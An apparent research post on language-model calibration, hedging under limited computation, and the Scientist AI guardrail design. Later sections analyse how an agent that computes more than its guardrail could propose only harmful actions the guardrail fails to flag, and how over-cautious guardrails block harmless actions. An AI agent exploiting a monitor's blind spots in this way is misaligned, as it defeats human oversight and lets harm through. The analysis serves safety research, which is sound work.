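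Logistic regression, a standard statistical method that fits an S-shaped curve by minimising log loss, can give probabilities that don't match how often the answer is yes, because it can't relabel its own outputs. In one example, the input is a single number x. Half of the cases are yeses, with x spread evenly between −1 and 3, and half are noes, with x spread evenly between −3 and 1. Between −1 and 1, yeses and noes are equally common. The best S-shaped curve still rises steadily through this range, so cases it gives 80 per cent are yeses only half the time, while those it gives 85 per cent are always yeses.

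The loss also has to be low on new data. Older image classifiers were trained repeatedly on small data sets, until the training loss no longer reflected the loss on new images, and they were often badly overconfident. Many language models see most of their training text only once, so their training loss stays close to their loss on new text.

### Base models that answer at once

A base model is a language model that has had only pretraining, which minimises log loss on a large body of text. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found that such models were often well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, where the whole answer is a single letter. Charts in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 show that the base model was well calibrated but lost much of its calibration after reinforcement learning. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints these charts.

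A model's confidence is harder to measure on open questions because it can phrase the same answer in many ways. If it puts 40 per cent on "Paris" and 30 per cent on "It's Paris", its probability for Paris is at least 70 per cent. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked a model each question 50 times, grouped the responses by meaning and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. They call a model semantically calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that the most common answer is right on 70 per cent of the questions where its share is 70 per cent.

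The more than 650 evaluations covered models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Two of the four data sets contain mathematics problems, one at school level and one mostly at competition level. The other two contain trivia and factual questions chosen to be hard for earlier GPT models. The models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or after a chain of thought.

Nearly all the base models that answered immediately were well calibrated, including those with less than a billion parameters. More accurate models were no better calibrated. That fits the theory, because relabelling takes much less ability than answering.

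The mathematics results are the most relevant to hedging over missing computation. A school word problem states everything needed to solve it, so a model that has to answer at once mostly lacks computation, though a small model may also have failed to learn the method. When a base model was often wrong on such problems, its answers were spread out to a matching degree. This suggests that pretraining can produce a calibrated hedge when the model can't compute the answer.

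Training on one token at a time can calibrate a model's confidence in the meaning of whole answers, because correcting miscalibration lowers the log loss. Suppose a model assigns 70 per cent probability to its top answer on questions where that answer is right 60 per cent of the time. Multiplying the probability of every phrasing of that answer by 0.64 and rescaling the total to 1 would lower its confidence to 60 per cent and reduce its log loss by about 0.03 bits per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model's confidence in its top answers is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this type lowers its log loss.

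This is difficult because the model writes from left to right. To make "Paris" less likely, it also has to lower the probability of an opening such as "It's", to the extent that "Paris" tends to follow. The model therefore has to estimate its own confidence before it writes anything. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small extra circuit could make the adjustment if the model had such estimates at every step. They conjecture that training finds this adjustment, and the experiments support the conjecture.

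### Reasoning before answering

On the mathematics problems, base models that wrote out a chain of thought were badly calibrated and underconfident. Confidence in an answer was measured as the share of chains of thought that led to it, so 30 out of 50 counted as 60 per cent. But on the school-level problems, the most common answer was almost always right.

The network could correct this only by favouring that answer from the first word of its reasoning, before it has worked out where the reasoning leads. Written steps let a model use more computation than an immediate answer allows, so the model can't predict its own conclusion at the start. Calibration therefore takes some computation too, though usually far less than finding the answer. A network can't correct a bias in its confidence without some estimate of how confident it is.

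Nakkiran and colleagues tested this explanation on five base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. For each model, they trained a small add-on to predict immediately what spread of answers the model would give to a school-level problem, regardless of which answer was right. Models whose spread was easier to predict were better calibrated, as the explanation implies.

Developers usually turn a base model into an assistant by training it further. Many of the assistants in these evaluations were miscalibrated, typically overconfident, even when they answered immediately. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base version and a version trained on example conversations with log loss were both fairly well calibrated. A third version, which had also gone through direct preference optimisation, was much less well calibrated. This method trains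 a model to favour the responses that a judge preferred. The result suggests that the change of objective caused the miscalibration, rather than further training as such, though the comparison covers only one family of models.

### Why tests reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests encourage this overconfidence. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1 per cent chance of being right scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave some, but its marking scheme could still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained false statements.

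They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold t. A right answer would still earn 1 point and "I don't know" would earn 0, but a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. A model that is right with probability p then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points for answering. This is positive exactly when p is greater than t. The threshold changes the best response for a chess predictor that is right 70 per cent of the time:

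| Stated threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.70 | Answer |
| 50% | 1 | 0.40 | Answer |
| 75% | 3 | −0.20 | "I don't know" |
| 90% | 9 | −2.00 | "I don't know" |

(Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for the 75 per cent threshold, but their formula gives 3.)

A single threshold reveals only whether the model's confidence is above or below it. Varying the threshold reveals more. Multiply all the points by 1 − t, so that a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t, and let t range evenly from 0 to 1. A model with confidence q answers whenever t is below q. On average it earns q − q²/2 if its answer is right and loses q²/2 if its answer is wrong. These averages reward honest confidence, because they equal half of

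c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score.

### Training with scored confidence

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) uses this expression as the reward in reinforcement learning. The model writes out its reasoning, gives an answer and then states its confidence q. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward reaches its maximum of p² when q equals p. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its real chance of success.

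Replacing the Brier score with log loss would spoil this. With the loss in bits, an answer that has a 70 per cent chance of being right would score 0.70 − 0.88 = −0.18 on average, even with honest confidence. A nonsense answer with a stated confidence of 0 would score 0, so the model would do better by being wrong on purpose. This happens because the model chooses which answer its confidence refers to. A predictor can't avoid the loss this way if it must spread its probability over all possible answers and its loss depends on the true one.

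Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter base model separately on two kinds of question. The first came from HotpotQA, a data set whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of these questions, so information needed for the answer was often missing. The second kind was math problems, which normally contain the information needed to solve them. They measured calibration error by sorting answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy.

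| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Mathematics accuracy | Mathematics calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 56.1% | 0.39 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 72.9% | 0.26 |
| Reward with scored confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 72.7% | 0.10 |

Scoring the model's stated confidence during training barely reduced accuracy and removed most of the calibration error. After training for right answers only, a randomly chosen right answer on HotpotQA had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 50 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. With scored confidence, the figure was 69 per cent. The remaining calibration error was larger in mathematics, but the two data sets differ in too many ways to attribute this to missing computation.

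The improvement carried over only partly to other subjects. On six data sets that the HotpotQA-trained models had not seen, the average calibration error was 0.46 for the model rewarded for right answers, 0.21 for the model trained with scored confidence, and 0.40 for the base model before this training. Even the better-calibrated model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers.

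The base model's poor figures are compatible with the good calibration that Nakkiran and colleagues found, because the two studies measured different things. Nakkiran and colleagues counted how often a base model gave each answer, while Damani and colleagues asked the model to write down its confidence as a number. A model can have well-calibrated probabilities and still describe them badly. Reading the probabilities directly doesn't solve the problem for a model that reasons first. Damani and colleagues also trained a model only for right answers and measured its confidence by the average probability of the words in its final answer. The calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.36, because the model had usually reached an answer during its reasoning.

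Asking for more reflection helped only a little. When the model trained for right answers had to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its calibration error fell from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with a reward that scored its confidence reached 0.09 without that analysis, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

### Does longer thinking help?

The evidence is mixed on whether the extra computation from more thinking makes a model's confidence more accurate. Mei and colleagues (2025), cited by Damani and colleagues, found that deeper reasoning can make models more overconfident, but that reflecting on an answer can improve calibration. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment by Lacombe and colleagues in which larger reasoning budgets made models more overconfident, with accuracy falling sharply while confidence stayed high.

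*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) suggests a possible cause. The first few words of a chain of thought may commit the model to a hypothesis, and because later steps depend on those words, they will tend to agree with the hypothesis whether or not it is true. This agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among independent attempts, so if the model's confidence rises with it, extra thinking makes the model more confident without making it more accurate.

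Their own experiment does little to confirm this. They tested an 8-billion-parameter model on 47 trick questions at four reasoning budgets, from none to about 2,048 tokens. They reported that calibration error fell from 0.104 with a light budget to 0.050 with a medium one and 0.015 with the heaviest, although their theory predicts that it will eventually rise. They also reported that average confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 0.25 at every budget. These results can't both be true of the same answers, because calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy.

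### When only computation is missing

Kalai and colleagues analyse missing knowledge and missing computation separately. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, they show that a calibrated base model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear only once in its training data. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent wrong. More computation wouldn't help, because birthdays follow no pattern.

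One example of missing computation is decrypting a message without the secret key. If the training data contain enough encrypted messages with their solutions, unlimited computation could recover the key, but a secure system makes this infeasible. The best hedge is then close to uniform, as with a pseudorandom generator. But if there are a million possible messages and the model answers by sampling one from that distribution, the answer will almost certainly be wrong. A reader who sees only that sample can mistake it for a confident answer, even though the distribution was an honest hedge.

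A program could avoid falsehoods by looking up or calculating the answers to a fixed list of questions and replying "I don't know" to everything else. But it would poorly predict text in which people usually give answers. Log loss rewards a model for predicting the next words in a text, so the model learns to say "I don't know" only to the extent that writers do.

Letter counting is a more everyday case. Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and told it to answer only if it knew. In ten attempts it answered 2 or 3, never the correct answer, 1. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled out the word letter by letter and counted correctly. Language models receive text in chunks such as "EEP", so they need an extra step to recover the letters even though the question contains the spelling. DeepSeek-V3 was not hedging well, since none of its answers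 was right. But it was an assistant, not a base model, so its answers are little evidence of what log loss alone would have produced.

A stricter test would require immediate answers to questions that a model reliably solves with written steps, such as long multiplication. In 4,837 × 6,291 = 30,429,567, rounding gives the leading 30 and multiplying the last digits gives the final 7, but the digits in between take most of the full calculation. A model that hedges honestly would put nearly all its probability on one value for each easy digit and spread it over several values for the others. Questions about the outputs of short programs, or about statements with short proofs, could also work. The school-level problems used by Nakkiran and colleagues come fairly close, because written reasoning usually led to the right answer there. But an average over a whole data set can mix questions that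 a model couldn't compute in time with questions that it hadn't learned how to solve.

### Predictors trained only on log loss

Base models are the closest existing systems to a predictor trained only on log loss. Their results suggest that such a predictor wouldn't be very overconfident on familiar kinds of question, as long as it can estimate its own confidence with little computation. The overconfidence that comes from rewarding right answers arises in later training, so it is no reason to expect overconfidence from log loss alone.

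However, a base model's probabilities are about what people write. Nakkiran and colleagues expect base models to be miscalibrated on TruthfulQA, a data set of common human misconceptions, because the right answers differ from what the training text suggests. The Predictor in the Scientist AI design has to give the probability that a claim is true, and good calibration on text doesn't guarantee good calibration on truth. The difference between what people write and what is true largely disappears where the training data include checked answers, as they can for arithmetic and many games.

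Training also puts little pressure on a predictor to correct overconfidence on rare questions. If a predictor gives 99 per cent but is right only 70 per cent of the time on one question in 10,000, correcting this would reduce its average loss by only about 0.0001 bits per question. If it also gives 99 per cent to many easy questions where it is nearly always right, calibration on the full data set would hardly reveal the failure. Calibration on safety questions needs to be measured separately because they may be both rare and hard to compute. It also needs to be checked when a predictor writes out its reasoning, since base models lost their calibration on mathematics when they reasoned before answering, even without reinforcement learning.

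## How much usefulness does hedging cost?

If it rains on 30 per cent of days in some town, a forecaster who says "30 per cent" every morning is perfectly calibrated. The forecast is also nearly useless, because it never gives anyone a reason to treat one day differently from another. In 2007 the statisticians Tilmann Gneiting, Fadoua Balabdaoui and Adrian Raftery proposed that forecasters should maximise sharpness subject to calibration. For rain forecasts, this means giving probabilities as close to 0 or 100 per cent as possible while staying calibrated. A bounded predictor that hedges honestly is calibrated, so its users can trust its probabilities, but they lose the sharpness that more computation would have given them.

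### What a bit is worth

Betting gives the simplest conversion from log loss to value. In 1956 John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, considered a gambler who bets repeatedly and reinvests the winnings. At fair odds, the gambler's money grows fastest in the long run if the share staked on each outcome equals the probability of that outcome. If the bookmaker's odds imply a probability b for the outcome that happens, and the gambler staked a share q on it, the bet multiplies the money by q/b. In doublings, that is

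log₂ (q/b) = log₂ (1/b) − log₂ (1/q),

which is the bookmaker's log loss minus the gambler's. Each bit of log loss saved is worth one doubling of the money.

Suppose a bookmaker offers even odds on whether White can force a win in the earlier chess positions. A gambler who hedges at 70 per cent on the piece-counting rule multiplies the money by 1.4 when the rule is right and by 0.6 when it is wrong. Seven right answers and three wrong ones turn $1 into $2.28. A gambler who bluffs at 99 per cent on the same rule and the same ten positions is left with about a tenth of a cent. Hedging avoids this loss but gains only 0.12 bits per bet, while the deep computation gains 0.92, which would turn $1 into about $585 over ten bets.

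Most people who use a forecast are choosing between a few options, and a better probability helps them only if it changes their choice. For example, a guardrail checks each action an AI agent proposes and blocks those that look dangerous. If blocking a harmless action incurs a loss of 1 and allowing a harmful one incurs a loss of L, blocking is the better choice when the probability of harm is above 1/(1 + L). When L is 99, the threshold is 1 per cent. Raising an estimate from 0.1 to 0.9 per cent then leaves the decision unchanged, but the smaller rise from 0.9 to 1.1 per cent reverses it.

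Log loss combines the losses of users with every possible threshold. Suppose a user with threshold t loses t for each false alarm and 1 − t for each miss. Adding up these losses over all thresholds between 0 and 1, with weight 1/(t(1 − t)), gives exactly the log loss in nats. A threshold of 1 per cent gets about 25 times the weight of a threshold of 50 per cent. Log loss is therefore a reasonable score when nobody knows who will use the predictor, but a particular user may gain nothing from a reduction in log loss.

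### A guardrail that cannot compute harm

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000,000 actions, of which 1,000 are harmful, and the guardrail's predictor can't distinguish the harmful ones from the rest. Its best hedge is to give every action a 0.1 per cent probability of harm. This is perfectly calibrated, but any threshold either blocks all the actions or allows them all.

Now suppose that a feature that takes little computation to check, such as whether the action changes system files, picks out a group of 10,000 actions that contains 800 of the harmful ones. The predictor can then give 8 per cent inside the group and about 0.02 per cent elsewhere. A threshold of 1 per cent blocks the whole group, which stops 800 harmful actions and 9,200 harmless ones, and lets the other 200 harmful actions through.

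Whether this helps depends on the cost of a missed harm, measured in needless blocks:

| Cost of a missed harm | Best policy without the feature | Total cost | Best policy with the feature | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Allow all | 5,000 | Allow all | 5,000 |
| 100 | Allow all | 100,000 | Block the group | 29,200 |
| 1,000 | Block all | 999,000 | Block the group | 209,200 |
| 10,000 | Block all | 999,000 | Block all | 999,000 |

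The feature is useful when a missed harm is between 11.5 and 4,949 times as bad as a needless block. Below that range, even the suspicious group isn't worth blocking. Above it, even a 0.02 per cent risk is too high, so the guardrail has to block everything until it can find the remaining 200 harmful actions. A predictor that could compute the harm of each action would reduce the loss to zero in every row, so the loss from hedging is greatest where a missed harm is worst.

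The improvement has little effect on average log loss. The feature cuts the total loss from about 11,400 bits to 6,800, a reduction of less than 0.005 bits per action. A network with limited capacity might not learn the feature unless training gave such questions extra weight, as the Scientist AI design requires for safety questions.

### What Scientist AI does with a hedge

The Predictor in the Scientist AI design can serve as a guardrail for an agent. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested putting confidence intervals around its probabilities to show how much error limited computation might have caused. The 2026 version uses the estimated error as a safety margin. If the limit on the probability of harm is h and the Predictor's error is at most δ, the guardrail should allow an action only when the Predictor puts that probability below h − δ. With a limit of 1 per cent and an error of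 up to 0.5 percentage points, the guardrail would allow only actions with a predicted probability of harm below 0.5 per cent, and it would allow no actions at all if the error could be a full percentage point.

However, the error bound holds only with high probability, and a margin protects people only if the bound also holds on the harmful actions. In the guardrail example, suppose enough computation would show that every action is either certainly harmful or certainly harmless. A predictor that assigns every action a 0.1 per cent probability of harm is then within 0.1 points of the right answer on 99.9 per cent of the actions. A margin of 0.1 points would seem sufficient, but the guardrail would allow every action, including the 1,000 harmful ones, on which the predictor is wrong by almost 100 points.

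The 2026 paper's definition of "epistemic caution" has the same limitation. It requires the Predictor to become ever less likely, as training compute grows, to give a confident answer that the Bayesian posterior doesn't support. At the 1 per cent level, an answer below 0.5 per cent is a failure if the posterior is above 1 per cent. When harm is rare, a hedge at the base rate looks the same as a confident "no", so the uninformed predictor fails on 1,000 questions in a million, a rate that sounds excellent.

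The guardrail uses a separate rule for abstention. It divides the predicted odds of harm if the system releases an answer by the odds if it withholds the answer, and withholds it when the natural logarithm of that ratio reaches a threshold α. For the agent's actions, with a background risk of 0.01 per cent when the guardrail blocks, the log ratio is 6.8 in the suspicious group and 0.7 elsewhere, so a threshold of 3 blocks only the suspicious group. Without the feature, the log ratio is 2.3 for every action, so the guardrail again has to treat them all alike.

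This rule assumes that withholding is the safe choice. Bengio and colleagues say that cases where abstaining is itself risky need separate analysis. A doctor who needs an answer in an emergency is presumably one such case. They also point out that many individually acceptable releases could add up to a large risk, and they suggest dividing a total risk budget among the releases. In the example, 990,000 actions, each with a 0.02 per cent chance of harm, add up to about 200 expected harms. The 2025 proposal adds that the guardrail can refer ambiguous or high-risk cases to people. Those reviewers might approve many of the 9,200 harmless actions in the suspicious group.

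Margins and abstention make the guardrail more careful without making the Predictor any sharper. Explicit reasoning with the Explainer's statements might do that. Bengio and colleagues compare such extra computation to AlphaGo's search through moves, which refined its network's judgements. Suppose the Predictor gives a script a 0.02 per cent chance of causing harm, and the Explainer then suggests "this script overwrites the only backup". If the Predictor gives that statement 30 per cent, and gives harm 90 per cent if it is true and 0.01 per cent if it is false, the new estimate is

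0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.27,

or 27 per cent, and the guardrail blocks the script. The gain depends on the Explainer finding the right statement. It also depends on the probabilities staying calibrated after the reasoning, which they did not for base models on mathematics problems.

### Trusting the most worried theory

A more cautious approach uses the worst plausible case instead of the average over theories. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, introduce it with a committee of equally wise people, one of whom has the correct theory of the world, though nobody knows which. A majority vote may overrule the member who is right, but if the committee adopts its members' highest estimate of harm, that estimate can't be lower than the correct member's.

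Real theories are not equally plausible, so the paper takes their posterior probabilities into account. Five invented theories show the effect:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of harm under the theory | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1% | 0.60% |
| B | 25% | 1% | 0.25% |
| C | 10% | 30% | 3.00% |
| D | 4% | 90% | 3.60% |
| E | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |

The ordinary Bayesian estimate is the sum of the products, about 7.5 per cent. One of the paper's cautious rules selects D, the theory with the largest product, and uses its estimate of 90 per cent. If the observations are independent draws from the same distribution and the correct theory has a prior above zero, the rule's estimate is eventually at least as high as the true risk and stays that way. The theorem sets no limit on how much data this takes.

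Another rule works without independent data. It ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories above it. With α at 0.1, theory C stays because its probability of 10 per cent is more than a tenth of the 95 per cent combined probability of A, B and C, while D drops out. The highest estimate among A, B and C is 30 per cent. Lowering α to 0.03 brings D back and raises the highest estimate to 90 per cent.

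The guarantee for this rule has a short proof. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior probability of the correct theory never falls below δ times its prior. If α is smaller than that product, the correct theory always passes the test, because the combined probability it is compared with is at most 1. The highest risk estimate among the theories that pass is then at least the true risk at every step.

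Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a slot machine that has ten arms and can explode. Each arm has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determines which features add to its average reward. The agent knows the features and has to infer the list from noisy rewards. It favours arms it expects to give high rewards, but any reward above a fixed limit makes the machine explode and ends the game. Each game lasts at most 25 rounds. A guardrail rejects any arm whose estimated risk of explosion is above a threshold, and the game also ends if it rejects every arm.

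Over 10,000 games per setting, the results depended heavily on α. With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every arm, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α near 1, it rarely rejected an arm, and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values performed much like the ordinary Bayesian average, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse. The rule based on the largest product was also very conservative, though the experiment violated the rule's assumption of independent data.

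Even a guardrail that used the true risks allowed many explosions at a threshold of 10 per cent, because small risks accumulate. An agent that took a 10 per cent risk in each of 25 rounds would have a 93 per cent chance of setting off an explosion.

The useful values of α were too large for the theorem to help. There are 1,024 possible hidden lists, all equally likely at the start, so a 95 per cent guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005. At larger values, the estimates were in practice at least as high as the true risk much more often than the theorem guarantees, but there is no proof that this will always hold.

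These bounds deal with missing data. A computer can go through 1,024 lists exactly, so the experiment involved hardly any computational uncertainty. If a predictor can't work out what an action would do, it may estimate a 0.1 per cent risk of harm under every theory, including the correct one, so the maximum across theories is also 0.1 per cent. Bengio and colleagues list approximation error as an open problem. They also say that finding the set of plausible theories is much harder than approximating the posterior, so extra caution takes more computation.

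### When caution blocks too much

A guardrail that rejects nearly everything is safe but of little use. The slot-machine results suggest that this is a practical problem, and more data may not remove it. Bengio and colleagues note that some simple theories could fit any amount of data and still treat harmless actions as harmful. They would like to limit how much this hampers the agent, and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help.

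When the guardrail blocks an action, the system could fall back on a simpler AI that stays within narrower bounds, an option mentioned in the 2025 proposal. The guardrail's hedges can also help determine where more computation is worthwhile. In the example with a million actions, suppose a missed harm counts as a loss of 100 and a slower check can determine for certain whether an action is harmful. For an action in the suspicious group, the check is worth up to 0.92, the average loss from needless blocking there. For any other action, it is worth up to 0.02. If each check adds a loss of 0.10, checking only the suspicious group reduces the total loss from 29,200 to 21,000. Checking all the actions would result in a total loss of 100,000.

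A rough hedge can therefore save a lot of computation. But it does not flag the 200 harmful actions outside the group, and these still get through.

### Questions selected for being hard

A predictor's calibration record applies to the mix of questions used to measure it, but an agent doesn't choose its actions at random from that mix. Suppose the agent prefers profitable actions, and the 10,000 most profitable actions outside the suspicious group include 150 of the 200 harmful ones. The guardrail gives each a risk of 0.02 per cent, but the real rate is 1.5 per cent, about 74 times as high. This can happen without anyone trying to deceive the guardrail, and while its probabilities are still calibrated over the full million actions.

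Bengio and colleagues built the same conflict into the slot machine, where the arms that pay best are also the most likely to explode. At large values of α, the guardrail overestimated the risk in a good share of all cases, as a cautious system should, but it usually underestimated the risk for arms with a true risk of 50 per cent. The overestimates came mostly from safer arms, so the overall results obscured the more important underestimates at 50 per cent.

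Deliberate selection would be worse, because an agent that could compute more than the guardrail might find the 200 unflagged harmful actions and propose only those. Bengio and colleagues leave open the question of how to make sure that an agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator. The 2026 paper's guarantee of epistemic caution also holds only on average across questions, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some rare questions may still get overconfident answers. The paper doesn't cover adversarial questions.

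One reply is that the average in the 2026 paper covers the questions that arise in deployment, however the system selects them. If the Predictor converges to the posterior on those questions, ordinary selection causes no harm in the limit. This convergence is an assumption rather than a result, and it is hard to satisfy when the agent changes its proposals in response to the guardrail. Multicalibration would help where a test in its class can recognise the selected group, but the tests fail to do so if the agent computes more than they do.

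In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues address this problem by requiring the guardrail to be at least as cognitively capable as the AI it guards, and they add run-time defences. This seems right, but hedging then saves much less computation, because the guardrail can't rely on a quick rule for questions where the agent it supervises can compute the answer.

Developers can at least measure the effect of selection by auditing the most profitable actions. In the example, the guardrail predicts about 2 harmful actions among the 10,000 most profitable actions it allowed, but a thorough audit would find 150. An audit of 10,000 actions drawn at random from everything outside the suspicious group would miss the problem, because it would find about 2, as predicted.

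### Competition from systems that compute more

People who need an answer will often prefer a system that works it out to one that hedges. Bengio and colleagues consider a version of this objection: an AI has to run experiments, gather information and use tools to be competitive, so a system that only predicts would lose out.

They reply that the code around the Predictor can search databases, execute programs or run simulations, and then include the results in the next question. To prevent tools from being used to steer the world, they allow a tool only if it reduces the error on the current question. Any trained component that selects tools must be judged only by whether its calls lower prediction error. A predictor that can't multiply two long numbers in a single pass could therefore use a calculator, and its user would never see the hedged probabilities.

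The paper also argues that the design gives up no predictive power in principle. A Predictor that came close to its target could reproduce an ordinary language model's next-word probabilities, using the same data, architecture and compute. This argument is informal and concerns what a trained Predictor could represent. The paper doesn't test whether training would produce such a Predictor. Tools help mainly with questions that someone knows how to compute, which may not include how an agent's plan would affect the world.

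### Honest mistakes

The safety guarantee in Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper covers only coordinated errors and explicitly excludes harm from "honest but uncoordinated mistakes due to lack of data or compute." A guardrail that lets 200 harmful actions through because it couldn't compute their effects may still be honest in the paper's sense, which is that it reports its best approximation to the posterior.

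A bounded predictor's coordinated and uncoordinated mistakes could be hard to tell apart. If the 200 actions all use the same mechanism and the guardrail can't follow it, the guardrail will approve all of them for the same reason. The errors then form a pattern without any hidden goal, and an agent that discovers the mechanism can use it repeatedly. Such a pattern need not be rare, because a single missing computation is enough to produce it.

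## Can training be arranged so that hedging wins over search?

Log loss has no term for computation, which is why following the lines of play always beats hedging in the chess example. Developers could add one by charging c bits for every step a predictor takes, so that training minimises

log loss + c × steps.

Suppose the full computation takes 40 more steps than counting the pieces. It lowers the loss from 0.88 to 0.08 bits, so the two methods tie at a penalty of 0.80/40 = 0.02 bits per step, and the hedge does better than the full computation at any higher penalty. Shorter searches may still do better than the hedge, so the table adds predictors that look one or two moves ahead, with invented step counts. It leaves out the steps for counting the pieces, which all four methods share.

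| Method | Extra steps | Log loss (bits) | Total at 0.01 per step | Total at 0.03 per step | Total at 0.05 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| One move ahead | 4 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Two moves ahead | 14 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 1.23 |
| Full computation | 40 | 0.08 | 0.48 | 1.28 | 2.08 |

With a penalty of 0.03 bits per step, the full computation loses far more to the penalty than it gains in accuracy, but looking one move ahead still scores better than hedging. Hedging scores best only when the penalty is above 0.04 bits per step. A developer who sets the penalty just high enough to discourage the full search may therefore still get a predictor that looks one move ahead.

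The penalty on computation doesn't affect calibration, because it depends on the steps taken and not on the probability reported. The best report after any given amount of computation is still the honest one. How often a question comes up also doesn't affect whether a search is worthwhile, provided the penalty applies only when the predictor runs the search. A search that helps on one question in 100,000 is then penalized on only one in 100,000.

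A penalty on each step of computation applies to search and other computation alike, though. If long multiplication takes 40 steps and reduces the loss by 10 bits, it is worth doing at any penalty below 0.25 bits per step. The same is true of a search through an agent's possible plans that takes as many steps and reduces the loss by as much. A penalty high enough to remove that search would remove the multiplication too.

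A penalty on each computation step would also conflict with Bengio and colleagues' requirement that only the exact posterior minimises Scientist AI's training objective. At 0.05 bits per step, the chess predictor that hedges has a lower total loss than the one that works out the answer, even on a larger computer.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) predicts that time penalties will discourage learned search (mesa-optimization), because they shift the work to training, which can prepare quick rules in advance. It also speculates that the shallowest or smallest circuit that solves a problem is never a mesa-optimizer.

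It also warns that the time penalty would leave fewer searches but could make the remaining ones less reliable. Evaluating the true objective for each candidate may take too long, so training may favour a search that uses a quicker substitute. A predictor might then rank explanations by how familiar they are instead of how probable they are.

### The speed prior

In 2002 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a much milder penalty on running time. His speed prior gives data a higher probability if short programs can produce them quickly. Each doubling of a program's running time halves its weight, a penalty of one bit.

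If counting the pieces takes one step and the full computation takes 41, the speed prior's penalty for the longer running time is log₂ 41, or 5.4 bits, for the whole collection of positions. With 10,000 positions, a linear penalty of 0.02 bits per step would add 8,000 bits for the 40 extra steps per position. The full computation saves about 8,000 bits of log loss, so the linear penalty roughly cancels its advantage, while the speed prior barely reduces it.

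Under the speed prior, search can win over hedging even when the search is infeasible to run. Trying every seed of a 256-bit pseudorandom generator multiplies the running time by about 2²⁵⁶, which adds only 256 bits to the penalty. Over a million bits of output, the search saves almost a million bits compared with hedging. To make hedging win, developers would need a penalty that grows faster with running time, or a strict time limit.

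### Learned halting

Penalizing each step works only if the network can vary how many steps it takes. In 2016 Alex Graves introduced Adaptive Computation Time, which repeats a network's step until a learned signal stops it and adds a penalty for computation to the loss. *PonderNet* (Banino, Balaguer and Blundell, 2021) describes that method as unstable and sensitive to the size of the penalty.

Their own network returns three things at each step: a prediction, an updated internal state, and the probability λₙ of halting now if it hasn't halted before. The overall probability of halting at step n is

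pₙ = λₙ (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λₙ₋₁).

The training loss is the average prediction loss, weighted by these probabilities, plus β times the KL divergence between them and a geometric prior. This prior is the distribution that results from halting with the same probability λ at every step.

Banino and colleagues say that they don't explicitly minimise the number of steps. The penalty pulls the network towards an average of 1/λ steps and rewards it for trying different numbers. But writing out the divergence shows that it contains a price per step. Ignoring the cap on the number of steps, it equals

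(average steps − 1) × log₂ (1/(1 − λ)) − H(p) + log₂ (1/λ),

where H(p) is the entropy of the halting distribution. After multiplying by β, the price is 0.15β bits per step when λ is 0.1 and 3.32β when λ is 0.9, about 22 times as much.

Banino and colleagues tested different priors on a parity task. The network failed to solve it only with λ = 0.9, which allows about one step on average. With λ = 0.1, the prior averaged ten steps, but the network settled on about three. In another test, they trained the network on strings with up to 48 relevant elements. On strings with 49 to 96, it took about five steps and was almost always right. Learned halting therefore saves computation on easy questions but allows more on hard ones, where search is most likely to help.

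Looped language models apply a similar idea to text, passing it through the same block of layers several times. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) introduced Ouro, a family of models with up to four loops, and replaced the geometric prior with a uniform one. This removes the penalty on each step and keeps only the reward for varied halting. The aim was to let the difficulty of the input determine the depth, without any general preference for less computation. *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* (Mishra, Padres and colleagues, 2026) reports that a halting gate trained without this penalty puts all its probability on the last loop. This is expected if extra loops lower the log loss and carry no penalty.

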